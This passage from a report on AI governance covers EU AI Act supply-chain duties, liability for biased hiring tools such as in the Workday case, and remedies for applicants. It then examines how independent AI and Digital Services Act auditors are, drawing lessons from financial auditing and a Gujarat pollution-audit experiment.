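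The Act also requires companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act leaves the details to the two companies. For the CV tool, a useful agreement would give the developer 60 days' notice of a new model version, access to the old and new versions during that time, and any results the supplier has on how the model treats different groups. The developer would not need the model's weights.

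However, the developer may have no contract with the model's maker if it gets the model through a cloud company. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways of handling this. Every supplier could deal directly with the provider of the high-risk system, or information could pass from one company to the next along existing contracts. Schnurr prefers the second approach and would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system.

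This is practical, because a provider cannot make agreements with companies it has never heard of. An AI agent might consult a search engine, for example, and the search company would not know it was helping to screen applicants. But a chain works only if every company in it passes on the questions and the answers. The Act barely covers agreements further up the chain, so the cloud company might have no right to the test results that the CV tool's developer needs. Schnurr accepts that regulators should clarify this. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series containing both of Schnurr's papers, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty.

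Schnurr suggests that suppliers give a regulator or a trusted third party any secrets they won't show to customers. The CV tool's developer could then learn that someone had checked the model for bias without seeing how the supplier trained it.

### Who has tools for the work

Companies also need tools to carry out these duties, and most of the available tools are for technical staff. For *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched 1,313 papers and selected 226 tools, including checklists, software and documentation templates. They sorted the tools by the role and the stage of an AI system's life that each addressed.

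Only 36.3% of the tools came with evidence that their creators had checked the tools' usability or effectiveness, and the researchers accepted even a hypothetical case study as evidence. Of these validated tools, 78.0% addressed the work of developers and 53.7% that of designers, a group that includes product managers. Only 18.3% covered organisational leaders, 11.0% covered end-users (in this study, people who work with the system's output, such as recruiters) and 9.8% covered affected communities.

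Coverage of the stages was similarly uneven. About half or more of the validated tools covered collecting data, processing data or building the model, but only 26.8% covered monitoring and 23.2% deployment. The fewest, 17.1%, covered the initial decision about whether AI would be an improvement. Only one validated tool involved affected communities in that decision. Most of the tools available to them concerned monitoring, by which time the system may already have harmed them.

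In the CV example, the developer switched models after the tool was on sale, and the employer had to notice the effect. Both happened at stages that have fewer tools. The counts don't measure the tools' quality, and one good monitoring guide might be more useful than 20 fairness metrics. Two of the validated tools, including the US Government Accountability Office's guide for auditors, covered every stage. The researchers left out tools meant for governments, so the study doesn't assess how well equipped policymakers are.

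### Developer, user or both

People who would hold developers mostly responsible argue that developers know the most and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* records a discussion in Singapore about what kind of supplier an AI developer is. If a developer is like a component manufacturer, it should answer for design flaws that only it can see, but if it is like a supplier of raw materials, it should answer only for their general quality. Some participants compared developers to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do.

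The CV tool's developer is more like a component manufacturer, because it designed the tool for hiring. The maker of the general-purpose model is closer to a supplier of raw materials, but unlike steel, a model that customers use over the internet can change after delivery.

The argument for putting the duty on the user is that the user chooses the purpose, sets the cut-off and deals with the applicants. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council, recognises that users' actions can also cause bias. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the US federal employment regulator and employment lawyers expect employers to check for bias in the tools they buy. But a small employer may have to accept a vendor's standard terms and may be unable to test the software.

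An American lawsuit is testing how far a developer can leave responsibility to its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. Some came within minutes of his applying. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)).

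In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, since Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Another surviving claim is that the software rejects people because of signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies this and told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control. The court has not found that the software is biased, but the ruling means that a developer can't get a case like this dismissed at the outset just by arguing that its customers are responsible. According to court filings cited by Sellers, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools, so one fault could affect far more people than any single employer's mistake.

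A third view is that developers and users should share the duty and settle the details by contract. Norhashim notes that banks already negotiate specific terms with AI developers because regulators hold the banks directly liable for failures and bias. Some model developers also promise to cover customers' losses from copyright claims. Insurance can cover other losses, but insurers need good information about the risks, and an insured company may take less care.

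*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* offers four principles for dividing the work: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the CV example, the developer would test each new model version, because it controls the change and can foresee the effect. The employer would be responsible for the cut-off and appeals. If the contract recorded this division, an auditor could check whether each company had done its part.

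The case for sharing responsibility is the strongest of the three, provided that the companies' contract doesn't decide what the applicant can claim. She never signed it and will probably never see it. It would be fairer to let her claim against either company and leave the two to divide the cost.

### What a rejected applicant can do

NIST's framework gives her no complaint procedure. Under the OECD's guidance, she could complain to a National Contact Point if the employer or developer is a multinational. Microsoft's fairness goal directs its warnings to customers, so she would depend on the employer to pass them on. If the developer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, she could complain to the certification body, or to the developer if it had adopted the control on reporting harm. In New York, she could read the employer's published impact ratios and report a missing audit. The Illinois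 law does not cover this kind of harm.

The AI Act gives her more. Article 86 (AI Act Service Desk, "Article 86") lets people ask the user of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The employer might tell her that she scored 62, that the cut-off was 70, and that her two-year gap lowered the score. She could then argue that the gap was irrelevant to the job. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, stresses that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively.

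But her own score can't show whether women as a group did worse, and the employer can explain only what it knows or has learned from the developer. She would have to complain to a market surveillance authority, which can demand the developer's records, to get evidence of a wider pattern. The EU's AI Office has also launched tools for reporting suspected breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*.

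Existing employees can get help earlier. If the employer planned to use the tool for promotions, it would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, and they could ask about bias before the tool rejected anyone.

### What policymakers are asked to do

The OECD's 2019 Recommendation calls on governments to invest in AI research and development; support the data, computing and other resources that AI depends on; create a policy environment that allows trustworthy AI to develop; prepare people for changes in work; and cooperate internationally. These aims are so broad that a government could pursue all five without deciding whether the developer or the employer should be responsible for a biased rejection of a job applicant.

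The AI Act calls for more specific work, including standards, guidelines and enforcement. The AI Office may also publish free model contract terms for suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. These would help small developers most, because they have little power to negotiate with the maker of a large model. But the terms would be voluntary, so a supplier could refuse them.

Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, with worked examples, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Engineers then wouldn't need to ask a lawyer about every update. Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change. Such checks would be worthwhile for the CV tool, because its developer could otherwise replace the model, the prompt and the scoring weights one at a time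 and never repeat the conformity assessment.

Participants in the Singapore discussion leaned towards sector-specific rules. A regulator that deals only with employment could specify who must test a hiring tool after a model update, which would be difficult in a law that also covers medical devices and border control. But some participants doubted that regulators understood AI well enough, and warned that frequent rule changes could cause confusion.

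## Whether auditors are independent, and what follows from their findings

Suppose the developer of the CV tool hires a firm to audit the tool for bias. The developer chooses and pays the firm, negotiates the scope of the audit and supplies the records. If the firm reports an impact ratio of 0.75, it risks losing the client to a more lenient auditor next year, so even an honest auditor has a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

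A company can also influence the result without pressuring the auditor, by leaving an awkward subject out of the scope or keeping the report secret. OpenAI's agreement with METR, for example, left out of the scope how well the company's safeguards had worked. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, cites precedents there of auditors compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them, and of companies that hid findings behind nondisclosure agreements.

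"Audit-washing" means using an audit to look accountable without being accountable. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes it as something powerful interests do to create the right impression. For example, the CV tool's developer could pay for an audit of its data security and then advertise the tool as "independently audited". Many employers would assume the audit covered fairness.

People disagree about what to call an outside auditor paid by the company it audits. ISO classes certification bodies as third parties. Some researchers call any contractor a second party and reserve "third party" for people with no contract, such as journalists. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and classes paid outsiders as internal auditors. A reader who sees "third-party audit" should therefore check who paid for it.

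### What auditors reported in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of AI auditing in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to AI audits, interviewed leading figures in ten sessions, and received 152 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit.

Most of these auditors had little power over what companies did with their findings. About 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make, although the survey did not measure what share of all recommendations companies ignored. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before release.

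The results also rarely became public. Of all survey respondents, 82% wanted the law to require some disclosure, but only four of 43 auditors provided a link to any audit results. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, said that if she demanded disclosure, clients "simply won't hire me".

HireVue, a maker of hiring software, commissioned ORCAA to audit it and decided the audit's scope. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results and objected that readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement to see the report. HireVue stopped using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced this only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

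### Which audits led to action

Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of audits. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examples of audit work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms, consultants and companies.

Journalists had the most effect. Their investigations contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing adverts. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order stopping Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. Regulators could impose fines, and Britain's data protection authority fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of audits by academics and consultants were usually unclear.

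The researchers think an audit's aims, scope and publicity matter more than who does it or when, and they do not conclude that outsiders are always better. Audits had more effect when auditors named a company and demanded something specific, and when they worked with the people harmed. However, the researchers chose well-known organisations as examples, so unsuccessful investigations by journalists and campaigners are probably missing. Some successes also depended on a court or regulator that could force the company to act.

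Both studies describe a period when few laws required audits. The survey's respondents ranked such laws as their top priority, and auditors named companies' refusal to be audited as one of their two biggest barriers. New York and the EU have since made some audits compulsory, which has largely removed that barrier for the companies covered but has done much less about the other problems.

### The EU's yearly audits of large platforms

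The largest working example comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as removing illegal content and protecting children, as well as the AI systems that recommend posts. In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), bringing the total to 28 (Law360, *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*).

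The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that they have not missed an error or omission. Platforms must give auditors access to data, documents and systems, let them interview staff, and not influence their methods or conclusions. This is much better access than most AI auditors get.

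But the platform chooses and hires the auditor, and checks the auditor's independence itself. It cannot hire a firm that has sold it related consulting, though it can hire its financial auditor. The auditor also bases its criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments". A company can therefore pass by setting itself a lenient target, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001, though here the auditor can object to the target in the report.

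EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the Big Four accounting firms, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) had predicted that traditional auditors, standards bodies and investors would largely shape the field, bringing their existing habits.

### How auditors handled broad duties

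Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including threats to fundamental rights, public debate and public health. No settled benchmark exists for how well a platform must do this. Albert read all 19 reports from the first round, published in 2024, and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process, whether it had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and whether its paperwork was in order.

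For example, a platform must do an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when an assessment is needed. They did not name a launch that should have triggered one, because doing so would have required them to define "critical".

FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, the only negative conclusions that any platform received on these articles in that round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed the influence of factors that the DSA requires platforms to consider, such as recommendation systems and advertising. X also claimed to have assessed risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment document.

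In the second round, in late 2025, auditors still struggled with broad duties. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 87% of conclusions were positive on the simple duty to keep records of risk assessments. On the duty to carry out the assessments, only 32% were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, while auditors reached no conclusion in 18% of cases.

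### What share of the findings were negative

Nineteen of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion. This sounds worse than it is, because a few failures were evidently enough to bring down the whole result. Among the separate conclusions on each duty, only 6% were negative, compared with 11% a year earlier. KPMG also reports large changes on particular duties:

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
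|---|---|---|
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | about 26% | 5% |
| Process reports of illegal content properly | 36% | 14% |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |
| Give priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |

KPMG sells these audits, so it benefits if they appear to work. The fall from 11% to 6% may also overstate the improvement. The percentages seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, so a platform could improve the average by moving from a negative conclusion to none. Four services were also new to the second round.

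Auditors also treated similar cases differently. In the second round, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single duty but gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. Facebook and Instagram were in the same position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

### X replaces its auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which had been investigating X since December 2023, might disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

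BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission is investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being held liable if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the advice, so the second report on X had no conclusions on the matters under investigation.

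Companies can have good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules on other kinds of audit require it. But X could expect BDO to follow its industry group's advice, and the change meant that FTI's criticisms disappeared from the latest report. Following that advice also removes the auditor's opinion where the public most needs one. An auditor could instead report its findings and note that the Commission might have further evidence.

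### What the Commission did, and the 2026 round

By January 2026 the European Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information under the DSA and opened 15 investigations as a result. Two had ended in binding commitments and one in a €120 million fine for X for breaching transparency rules. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million. In November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok was also in breach (European Commission, 2026).

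It is hard to tell how much the audits contributed, because the Commission makes its own legal findings and the investigation of X began before the first audit. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not ruled on whether auditors may withhold conclusions during an investigation. It is now evaluating the DSA and has asked the public for evidence (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). The evaluation gives it a chance to settle the question.

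Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in November 2026, and some were still missing on 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI's willingness to fail a paying client again is encouraging, but Pornhub had not changed its policy after failing the first time.

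Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir note that X mostly attributed the risk to images made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only whether X had considered the subject would miss this.

### What financial auditing shows about licensing

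One remedy is to license auditors so that a regulator can exclude incompetent or dishonest ones. Accreditation already partly serves this purpose for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. But in the 2022 survey, 75 respondents ranked accrediting AI auditors as their lowest priority for regulation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups.

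Financial auditing has had a strong form of licensing for more than 20 years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ended the profession's self-regulation by giving a non-profit corporation the power to decide who may audit American public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The Act also reduced one conflict of interest by limiting the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

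But companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left out that requirement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform in any field that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They cited a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

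Oversight also does not stop all misconduct, but it can catch and punish it. In November 2025 a British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. The DSA adopts financial auditing's limits on consulting, but it leaves out the stronger safeguard, an outside overseer, and lets the platform vet its own auditor.

### Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool

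The best evidence for a more radical remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who already worked under strict rules. The state certified each audit team, required science or engineering degrees, limited how many plants a team could audit, and made plants change audit firms after three years. It could also decertify dishonest auditors.

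The audits were still unreliable. Duflo and colleagues found that 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the state regulator divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

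- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
- They sent an independent team to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes together and could not separate their effects, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

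A similar scheme could work for the CV tool's impact ratio. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, choose an auditor at random and have a second auditor recalculate some of the ratios from the same records. New York's State Comptroller did something like this last step when it rechecked 32 companies and found far more problems than the city had. Rechecking a judgement, such as whether a platform had properly assessed its effect on elections, would be harder because two honest auditors might disagree.

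Drawing lots also requires enough qualified auditors. A firm that knows hiring software may not be qualified to audit a frontier model, so the regulator would have to draw from a small group of specialists or choose one itself. If the regulator gave each auditor a fixed term of several years, the company couldn't dismiss an auditor for a critical report, whereas X was free to do so.

### Protecting researchers and making auditors liable

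Researchers and journalists who have no contract with the company they audit don't risk losing a fee. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that their audits are vital to oversight of AI in the EU. But half of the third-party auditors in the 2022 survey lacked access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with none of the companies' own auditors. One journalist feared prosecution under a US computer crime law for collecting public data in breach of a website's terms.

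Legal protection for good-faith research would address that fear, and a right to data would address the lack of access. The DSA has offered more of both since October 2025, when detailed rules on access for approved researchers took effect. It is too early to judge these provisions, because the audits covering the previous year recorded no requests under them. Outsiders also can't make a company answer their questions, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can ignore or retaliate against them.

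Making auditors liable for bad work would give them a reason to be careful, but it may also lead them to say less, as the conclusions withheld under the DSA suggest. Auditors of frontier developers may refuse risky work. A better rule would probably penalise auditors who invent evidence or skip a promised test, and protect those who reach a reasonable conclusion that a regulator later rejects. This would be closer to the approach in Gujarat, where auditors' pay depended on whether they had measured pollution correctly.

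### From a finding to a correction

An independent auditor achieves little if the company can ignore the report. The mildest consequence is publication, which the DSA requires of platforms, so researchers could compare the audit reports and notice what had happened at X. But in New York, an employer with a bad result could often avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing, because the city rarely checked.

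Some frameworks go further and require companies to address the faults auditors find. Under the DSA, a platform must publish a second report on how it has responded to the audit, but X used its report to explain why it would not comply. ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, since a company must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate and can lose the certificate later. Losing it matters more if customers insist on certification. A fine hurts a company whether or not its customers care, but only if a regulator is willing to impose it.

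There is some evidence, of varying strength, that audits change conduct. After the MIT researchers published their error rates for programs that classify faces by gender, companies improved the products. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm in 2018 when an internal review found that it discriminated against women. These cases show that audits can work, but they don't establish how often.

The DSA figures cover many more duties, and platforms did correct some faults, such as failing to give users reasons. But an auditor's opinion only indirectly measures how a platform treats people, and KPMG found little evidence on whether the corrections would last. Platforms made less progress on harder subjects. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the platforms' risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they dealt with threats to public debate and elections.

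Only the Gujarat experiment compared similar companies under different audit systems and measured the harm itself. About six months after the last audits, pollution was modestly lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for plants far above the limit.
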